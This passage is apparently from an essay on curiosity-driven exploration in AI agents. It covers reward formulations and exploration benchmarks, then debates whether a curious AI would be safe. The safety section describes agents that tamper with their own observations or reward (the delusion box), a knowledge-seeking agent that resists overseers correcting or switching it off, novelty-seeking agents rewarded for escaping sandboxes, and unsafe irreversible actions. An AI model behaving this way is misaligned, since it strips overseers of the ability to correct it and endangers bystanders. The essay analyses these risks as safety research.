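They tested this on three problems: estimating an unknown function, the code-breaking game Mastermind, and a game of discovering how potions change stones. Without noise, rewarding plain surprise worked about as well as the new reward in the two games. They then added noise, for example by replacing all pegs of one colour in a Mastermind guess with random colours before scoring it. Agents rewarded for surprise learned less than agents acting at random, while the new reward still worked. Agents rewarded for surprise also did worse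 than random ones on the function problem, where some measurements were noisy from the start.

In all three problems, the result of an action doesn't depend on the current state, as in a series of separate experiments. In other environments the reward has a bias. On average,

r = information gain + carry-over − remainder.

The remainder is what the observation would still teach an agent that already knew all the later observations. It shrinks to zero in a long episode, because the later observations eventually reveal the environment's rules by themselves. Carry-over is how much an observation helps predict the next one even for an agent that already knows the rules, and it doesn't shrink. For example, an agent that sees a kitchen can expect to see it again a moment later, although it has learned nothing about how the house works. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward built from a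 finite number of the model's predictions can match information gain in every environment where results depend on both the current state and chance.

Amayuelas and colleagues summarise this too broadly, as showing that the method works only when actions don't change the environment. By the same mathematics, an ideal predictor's average surprise equals information gain plus noise. In a game with no randomness, the noise term is zero, so surprise is an unbiased reward even though every action changes the state. Even a biased reward can be useful.

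The proofs assume an ideal predictor, but large language models are often poorly calibrated. In practice, the context window also limits how long learning can continue, and the agent gets its reward only after the episode ends.

### Four tests and one experiment

Amayuelas and colleagues propose a behavioural test for each of the first four commitments:

- **Prediction.** The agent predicts the outcome of an action before taking it, and the tester compares the prediction with the result.
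- **Updating.** Its errors on held-out cases fall after a set of observations, and fall more than those of a control agent that didn't receive them.
- **Acting to learn.** Among actions of similar value to the task, it prefers the more informative one, and the preference disappears when the tester removes the intrinsic signal.
- **Retention.** Its accuracy survives the loss of its context if it keeps its stored memory, but not if it loses both.

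They offer no test for the fifth commitment. Passing the four shows that an agent behaves as required, without showing how.

A test of whether a model acts to learn could use three machines with 20 buttons each. Every press earns one point and lights a lamp in one of four colours.

- On machine A, each button has a fixed colour, and the agent has the full list.
- On machine B, each button has a fixed colour, but the agent hasn't seen any of them.
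- On machine C, the colour is random every time, and the agent has a record of 40 presses that makes this clear.

The agent gets 12 presses and is told that nothing happens afterwards, so that learning the colours has no value for the task. Pressing a new button on B yields log₂4 = 2 bits, and pressing any button on A or C yields none. All 60 buttons start unpressed, so a simple count-based bonus would not favour B.

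The scaffold prints the expected number of bits beside each machine. The tester runs this version 100 times, then runs it 100 times without the numbers (the ablation) and 100 times with the 2 moved to A or C (the control). The machines' names and order change between runs. With 100 runs, the margin of error on the average share of presses is at most about 10 percentage points.

| Presses on B, correct numbers | No numbers | Misplaced numbers | Likely explanation |
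|---|---|---|---|
| many | about chance | few | the printed numbers drive the choice |
| many | many | many | the model looks for information by itself |
| about chance | about chance | about chance | no preference for information |

As the researchers word the test, an agent passes only if its preference disappears when the novelty signal is switched off. Only the first pattern meets that condition, although an agent with the second looks more curious. The test suits agents with a separate novelty signal. If a model's curiosity is somewhere in its weights, nobody yet knows what to switch off to run the test.

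The chance rate also changes during a run. A random choice among unpressed buttons lands on B a third of the time at first, but only 20% of the time after ten presses on B. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) accounts for this by comparing each batch of choices with a random draw from the options that remain.

### What other scores miss

Most evaluations use simpler measures, the most direct of which is coverage. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) let agents explore three text environments without a task for up to 100 steps and measured what share of predefined places, objects and other facts they found. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5%, GPT-4.1 found 49.3%, and three small open models found 22% to 31%.

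The researchers then gave each explorer's notes to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, before it attempted a task. Notes from Claude Opus 4.5 raised its success rate by 8.6 percentage points, but Qwen3-4B's own notes lowered the rate by 2.2 points. Training Qwen3-4B on task rewards cut its coverage from 28.5% to 18.8%, but its notes then lowered success by only 0.8 points. These differences are small, but they don't suggest that higher coverage always makes exploration more useful. *SWE-Recreation* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents recreate software, therefore reports both how much the agent discovered and how much of that it implemented.

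Coverage also doesn't account for the dangers of exploring. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, simulated agents on a grid with slippery ice and deadly lava. The agent that sought information gain discovered the most states, but it kept testing the unpredictable ice and often slid into the lava. An agent that also valued control over its surroundings made more discoveries per death.

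Engländer and colleagues point out that task reward can't distinguish an agent that adapts to what it sees from one that repeats a pattern learned in training.

The *ARC-AGI-3* score is based on action efficiency, which penalises aimless exploring but counts the actions used to explore and to carry out a plan together. Zeng and colleagues tested their agent without its planning tools. When this agent entered one level, its program's predictions had passed all 252 checks, but the agent took 233 actions to finish the level, compared with 65 for the full agent. Its score was low because it planned badly.

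A high efficiency score alone doesn't show how an agent represents what it has learned, or whether it tests its predictions. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) compared agents that kept their theory of a game as text with agents that had to write and check a program. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, both kinds finished every public level in far fewer actions than people needed.

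Testing the predictions directly comes closer to the first two commitments. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) let people and five models from 2025 explore 43 small grid worlds without any reward. The players then had to fill in hidden parts of a scene, notice when a rule had changed, or reach a target arrangement. People did better on all three. Resets and pauses made up about a quarter of people's distinct actions, compared with under 7% for every model. After a reset, people often repeated the same moves, which looks like rerunning an experiment. The models often kept to their original rules even when they had detected evidence against them.

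That comparison favours people, because the human score for each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt. The test also doesn't measure why an agent explored, only what it learned.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | how much the agent found | whether the findings were useful, and what they cost |
| Task reward | whether the agent succeeded | whether it learned anything new |
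| Action efficiency | how few actions it needed | whether learning or planning made the difference |
| Prediction after exploring | what it learned | whether it acted in order to learn |

### Why one score can't rank explorers

Even with a perfect measure of one aim, the ranking of agents would depend on the environment they explored. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) simulated agents with six intrinsic rewards: novelty, surprise, information gain, empowerment, surprise combined with varied actions, and a reward that favoured rare states and states that lead to isolated areas. They scored each agent on how fast it discovered all states, how accurately it learned the effects of actions, and how evenly it spread its visits.

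The main environments had 100 states, 64 of them in four rooms joined by corridors. The researchers varied the rooms and ran each agent for 2,000 steps in 50 versions of each type.

| Environment | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|
| Ordinary rooms | novelty, surprise and information gain discover states about equally fast |
| One room that is easy to fall into | novelty discovers states fastest, because the other two keep testing actions that lead back there |
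| One room with exits to many places | surprise and information gain learn the environment better, because novelty avoids returning to the room |
| One room with random movement | surprise stays in that room and visits the rest unevenly |

Changing only the layout of the states could reverse the ranking of the rewards. Novelty was among the best rewards for discovering states and learning the environment when the states outside a trap room formed a single line. It was among the worst when they formed a branching tree, because the agent sometimes went on to a new state and left other branches untried.

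On average across 135 further types of environment, agents seeking information gain did best on discovery and accuracy, and agents seeking novelty spread their visits most evenly. Agents seeking empowerment did badly on all three measures, although empowerment correlated with success among people playing Crafter. The simulated agents had to estimate how much control they had, and they judged unexplored places to be uncontrollable, so they stayed where they were.

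The right aim depends on what the exploring is for. Seeking information gain worked best when a reward was present from the start, and when one appeared later and the agent learned its location. Seeking novelty worked best when a reward appeared later unannounced, because an agent that keeps visiting every state finds it sooner. An equal mix of the two came close to the best result on all three measures of exploration.

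The simulated agents had perfect memories and planned with everything they had learned. Gruaz and colleagues note that limits on memory or planning could change which strategy is best. Language-model agents have both limits, so the mix that worked in these simulations may not be best for them.

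## Would a curious agent be a safe one?

An agent could pass every test in the last section and still be dangerous. Some people expect curiosity to make an AI safer, because a curious AI would find humans interesting or would have no reason to deceive itself. Critics reply that an AI's interest in humans would do little to protect them, and that exploring is risky in itself.

### Musk's case and Alexander's reply

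Elon Musk made the best-known case for curiosity as a safeguard in July 2023, when he introduced his company xAI. He proposed a "maximally curious" AI that tries to understand the universe. He argued that it would favour humanity because a world with people is more interesting than one without them, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

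Scott Alexander replied that month on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He pointed out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity rarely benefits the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also lose interest in happy people once it had learned all it wanted about them, or scan everyone and study simulations of them instead.

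Alexander also doubted that anyone could build such an AI reliably. Suppose trainers reward an AI whenever it acts curious, and it uncovers Mayan cities and sends probes to Neptune's moons. An AI that aims to know the position of every atom in the solar system could behave the same way. Once powerful enough, that AI might empty the solar system so that there were no atoms left to locate. Alexander preferred an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious and later tell it to stop, whereas an AI built only to be curious would have no reason to obey.

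Musk repeated his case in February 2026 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who asked why an AI would prefer humans to whatever it could turn them into. Musk answered that eliminating humanity would only slightly increase the number of identical robots, while the AI would lose the chance to see how humanity develops. He conceded that these were "only probabilities" and said he didn't expect humans to stay in control of something far more intelligent than they are.

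This is a better argument than the comparison with Mars, because it weighs what the AI would gain against what it would lose. But it assumes that the robots would all be alike, and Patel had in mind a million different kinds. It also gives the AI a reason to keep some people alive, but not to keep them free or well. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly objects that for an AI that values truth above all else, happy, free people are an inefficient way to produce truths.

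The supplement also cites an incident from July 2025. xAI had instructed its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok then attacked Jews and called itself "MechaHitler". The incident shows how badly an instruction can misfire, which fits Alexander's second objection, but it is weak evidence about curiosity because the instruction concerned political candour.

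### The delusion box

A more technical argument for curiosity concerns agents that tamper with their own observations. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies agents modelled on AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI treats every computable environment as a possible explanation of what it has observed, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

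Ring and Orseau asked what four kinds of agent would do with a "delusion box", which is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. An AI that reprogrammed the hardware that delivers its reward would be using one.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the reward signal | sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | reaching a goal, judged from its observations | shows itself that the goal is reached |
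| Prediction-seeking | the number of correct predictions | shows itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | what it learns about its environment | avoids constant use of it |

For the reward-seeker, let P be the probability it assigns to having a box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if it has one but doesn't use it. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P, because the reward is 1 whenever the box exists. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), because even a world without a box can't give more than 1. The agent will therefore use the box once

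P > 1/(2 − r̄).

If it expects an average reward of 0.5, it needs to be only two-thirds sure that the box exists.

The knowledge-seeker gains by ruling out possible worlds. Suppose eight remain, all containing a box, and each genuine observation rules out half of those left. Three observations will identify the true world. If the agent instead programs the box to show a string of ones, it will see the same ones in all eight worlds and rule out none of them, because the box shows only what the agent put there.

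Ring and Orseau argue for most of this informally rather than proving it. Their conclusion also applies only to an agent that seeks nothing but knowledge, while most agents in earlier sections combine a novelty bonus with a task reward. An agent with both could program the box to overwrite only the reward, so it would collect the maximum reward and keep learning. The *NetHack* agent that made itself hallucinate the oracle did something similar, although its training included an intrinsic reward.

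*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes a protection against the delusion box that doesn't rely on curiosity, which is to define an agent's goal over its model of the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that aims for a clean room would then gain nothing from a picture of one that it knows is fake. This requires an accurate model, and the paper illustrates the danger of an inaccurate one with a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

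Ring and Orseau also considered what happens when the environment can rewrite the agent's code. The reward-seeker then behaves as if its only aim were to survive, because it can collect the maximum reward as long as its code stays intact. The knowledge-seeker doesn't aim only to survive, but it too must prevent changes to its code to keep learning. They conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for a generally intelligent AI because it behaves as designed. But the people who might want to correct the AI or switch it off are part of its environment, and the same goal that keeps it from deceiving itself would give it a reason to resist them.

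### Information, noise and people

The 2011 knowledge-seeking agent looks for observations it considers improbable. This works in a world without chance events. If there are chance events, noise distracts the agent, as *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains, which makes it vulnerable to the noisy-TV problem.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed this with an agent called KL-KSA, which maximises expected information gain instead. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, show why improbability is misleading. The probability an agent assigns to an observation e is

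ξ(e) = Σ w·ν(e),

summed over all the worlds it considers possible. Here w is the agent's belief in a world, and ν(e) is the probability of the observation in that world. A low ξ(e) can come from the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in or from randomness within the worlds.

If an agent thinks a closed door is equally likely to lead to a kitchen or a bathroom, each possibility has a probability of 0.5, just like each result of a fair coin toss. But only opening the door teaches the agent how its surroundings are laid out.

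Orseau and colleagues show that KL-KSA also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, presumably because a trapped agent can't learn much more. This protects only the agent. For example, an agent standing outside an occupied house could burn it down without being trapped. KL-KSA's objective measures information and has no term for human interests, so two experiments that are equally informative now and later have equal value, even if one kills somebody. People matter to KL-KSA only as a source of information, as they do in Musk's argument.

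If an agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, it can gain only a finite amount of information. Once it could predict people as well as chance allows, it would have nothing more to learn from them. Alexander's worry that a curious AI would lose interest in human flourishing therefore holds for curiosity defined as seeking information. An agent that seeks improbable observations would not run out of them in a random world, but it would find static at least as rewarding as people. Alexander anticipated this problem too when he suggested that an AI drawn to complexity might replace humans with random noise.

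### Why trying everything is fatal

The arguments so far concern what a curious agent would do to others. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that enough exploration is also disastrous for the agent itself. Their theorem makes two main assumptions:

- **Asymptotic optimality.** In every computable environment, the agent eventually does as well as anyone could from its current position. An agent stuck in a trap can meet this condition, as long as it makes the best of the trap.
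- **No heaven.** In the real environment, the agent can't get close to the maximum reward and keep it there forever.

Under these assumptions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, the agent never again gets a recognisable opportunity to cause it with more than a negligible probability.

The proof shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it has pressed a red button 50 times without benefit. Everything it has seen also fits a world where the 51st press brings the maximum reward forever. If it never presses the button again, it will fall short of the best possible result in that world forever. Asymptotic optimality requires it to do well in that world too, so it must press again. The same argument applies after 51 presses, 52, and so on.

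Suppose that each press has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent. Its chance of surviving n presses is then at most 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% after 1,000 presses and less than 0.005% after 10,000. The agent escapes destruction only if it loses all access to dangerous actions, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated. They compare this to a mental hospital where patients can't have pens. Somebody with no means of harming themselves also can't do many other things.

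The theorem covers any event, including harm to bystanders. A weaker version applies to agents that are optimal only on average over time. For them, the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake, as it can in a video game with a restart button.

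An agent can escape the theorem by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues show how AIXI might do this. Action 0 always pays 0.5. Action 1 pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it will never pay. At the start there is a 25% chance that it pays immediately. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying it once is worth

0.25·1 + 0.75·(0.9·0.5) = 0.5875,

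which beats 0.5. If action 1 fails at step 100, however, the agent becomes about 99% sure that it will never pay. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops exploring. As a child, one of the researchers wondered whether he could fly by jumping from a great enough height, and likewise decided not to find out.

A novelty-seeking agent may also fall outside the theorem. If nothing counts as new twice, the agent has a reason to press the red button only once, but a single press of some buttons is enough to do harm.

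### Limits on novelty and on what the agent can reach

Researchers call the practical side of this problem safe exploration. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that a bad exploratory action loses some points in an Atari game but can crash a robot helicopter. It also warns that an agent that explores by following one plan for a long time could do more harm than one that moves at random. Language-model agents can follow such plans.

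One possible safeguard is to keep β, the weight on novelty, small. Suppose a new action would earn the agent a novelty bonus b and reduce its task reward by c. The agent will take the action if β·b is greater than c. A small β therefore prevents harm only if the reward includes a penalty for that harm. If deleting someone's backup files doesn't reduce the agent's task reward, any β above zero is enough to make it try. Small bonuses also add up. An agent that earns 0.01 per step for 1,000 steps collects ten times the reward of a task worth 1.

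A small β also doesn't determine what the trained agent will value. If new things led to task reward throughout training, an agent that seeks novelty for its own sake would score as well as one that seeks it only to complete the task. The two would behave differently only when novelty stopped helping. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the general argument with the example of human evolution, in which the tastes that led our ancestors to healthy meals now lead people to Oreos.

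There is little evidence that agents trained with a novelty bonus keep seeking novelty without it. Agents trained with random network distillation (RND) played with hazards in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but they were still receiving the bonus, so they were doing what their training rewarded. A better test would be to remove the bonus and see whether the agents still give up task reward for something new.

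*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discusses limiting where an agent explores. A small drone can experiment freely if it flies high enough that someone has time to rescue it after a mistake. For a language-model agent, the equivalent might be a disposable copy of a database. With this approach, designers don't have to include every possible harm in the reward, but someone has to know where the safe region ends. Designers can also program specific safeguards, such as making a helicopter climb when it gets too low. That works when they can list what might go wrong, which would be much harder for an agent that runs a power grid.

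### Mentors, vetoes and simulations

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action it considers best. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of handing over control approaches zero. In a simple simulated environment with traps, it did better than both its weak mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. But Mentee is only as safe as its mentor's exploration, so someone has to find a mentor who can be trusted to explore without causing a disaster.

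A person could instead veto dangerous actions and otherwise let the agent explore. Cohen and colleagues think this is better if the person can recognise the danger, because it interferes less with the agent. But they worry that a complicated and unfamiliar series of actions may be dangerous without looking it. A mentor would probably never take those actions, but might not know to forbid them. Novelty-seeking increases the risk, because it leads the agent toward the situations that people know least about.

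Vetoes also depend on people's time and attention. An agent may take too many exploratory actions, or take them too fast, for anyone to check them all. It therefore needs to judge which ones to ask about and have something safe to do while it waits. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) discusses self-driving vehicle accidents that investigators blamed mainly on people's failure to engage with the safety feature rather than on the feature itself.

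The remaining option is to let the agent seek novelty only in simulation. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) notes that researchers in evolutionary computation often avoid the problem similarly, by choosing low-risk test environments. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* predicts that some real-world exploration will still be necessary, because no simulator captures every complex situation. A novelty-seeking agent may also be drawn to the simulator's errors, since designers are least likely to have modelled unusual states well.

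Software agents have an advantage here, because a copy of a web application can behave almost exactly like the original. The copy has to be properly isolated, though, because an agent rewarded for reaching new states would also be rewarded for getting out of the test environment.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would remove exploration altogether. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he proposes AI systems that try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it, and that could monitor other agents. In a forum comment, he describes an AI that models the world like a pure scientist but doesn't run experiments to learn more. Such a system wouldn't be curious by the last section's standard, which requires an agent to act to learn.

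### From ideal agents to language models

None of these proofs applies directly to a language model. Aslanides and colleagues describe AIXI and its relatives as models of rational behaviour, not as practical algorithms. The theorem about trying everything assumes an endless run and doesn't specify when the disaster must happen. It also requires an agent that never stops exploring, while most of the language models in earlier sections explored too little. Ring and Orseau's agents have exactly the objective their designers wrote down, which Alexander thinks nobody can achieve. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* adds that language-model agents differ from those in the older theory in their open-ended choice of actions and the knowledge they start with.

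Language models' knowledge of risks should make exploration safer, but agents often fail to use it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* asks whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers. Language models have, in effect, already read the book. Yet *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) found that agents that know about a risk in general often fail to spot it in a record of actions, or to avoid it when they act. Larger models and more reasoning did not reliably fix this. A separate checker that reviewed a more abstract description of each proposed action made the agents significantly safer without making them less helpful. It could do some of the vetoing that a human would otherwise do, but it would need extra computation.

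*AURA-Eval* (2026) gave 20 newer models records of agents' work up to a risky moment and asked each model for the next thought and action. The scenarios varied in features such as how reversible the harm would be. Some came in pairs that shared a goal, but only one scenario in each pair offered a safe way to reach it. Frontier models chose an unsafe action 5–7% of the time when there was a safe way and 27–40% when there wasn't. The higher rates may be more relevant to a curious agent, because sometimes the only way to find out what a command does is to run it.

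*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) gave agents the option to quit when continuing looked too risky, and found that this made them safer. Quitting could also be the safe action an agent needs while waiting for a person to decide. A novelty reward would discourage quitting, since an agent that quits finds nothing new.

These three studies tested how agents handle risk during tasks, but did not compare the same agent with and without a novelty objective. Ye and colleagues, who do train language models to explore, warn that agents that explore better could interact with their environments in unexpected ways. They recommend restricted permissions, monitoring, constrained environments and human oversight of high-stakes actions.
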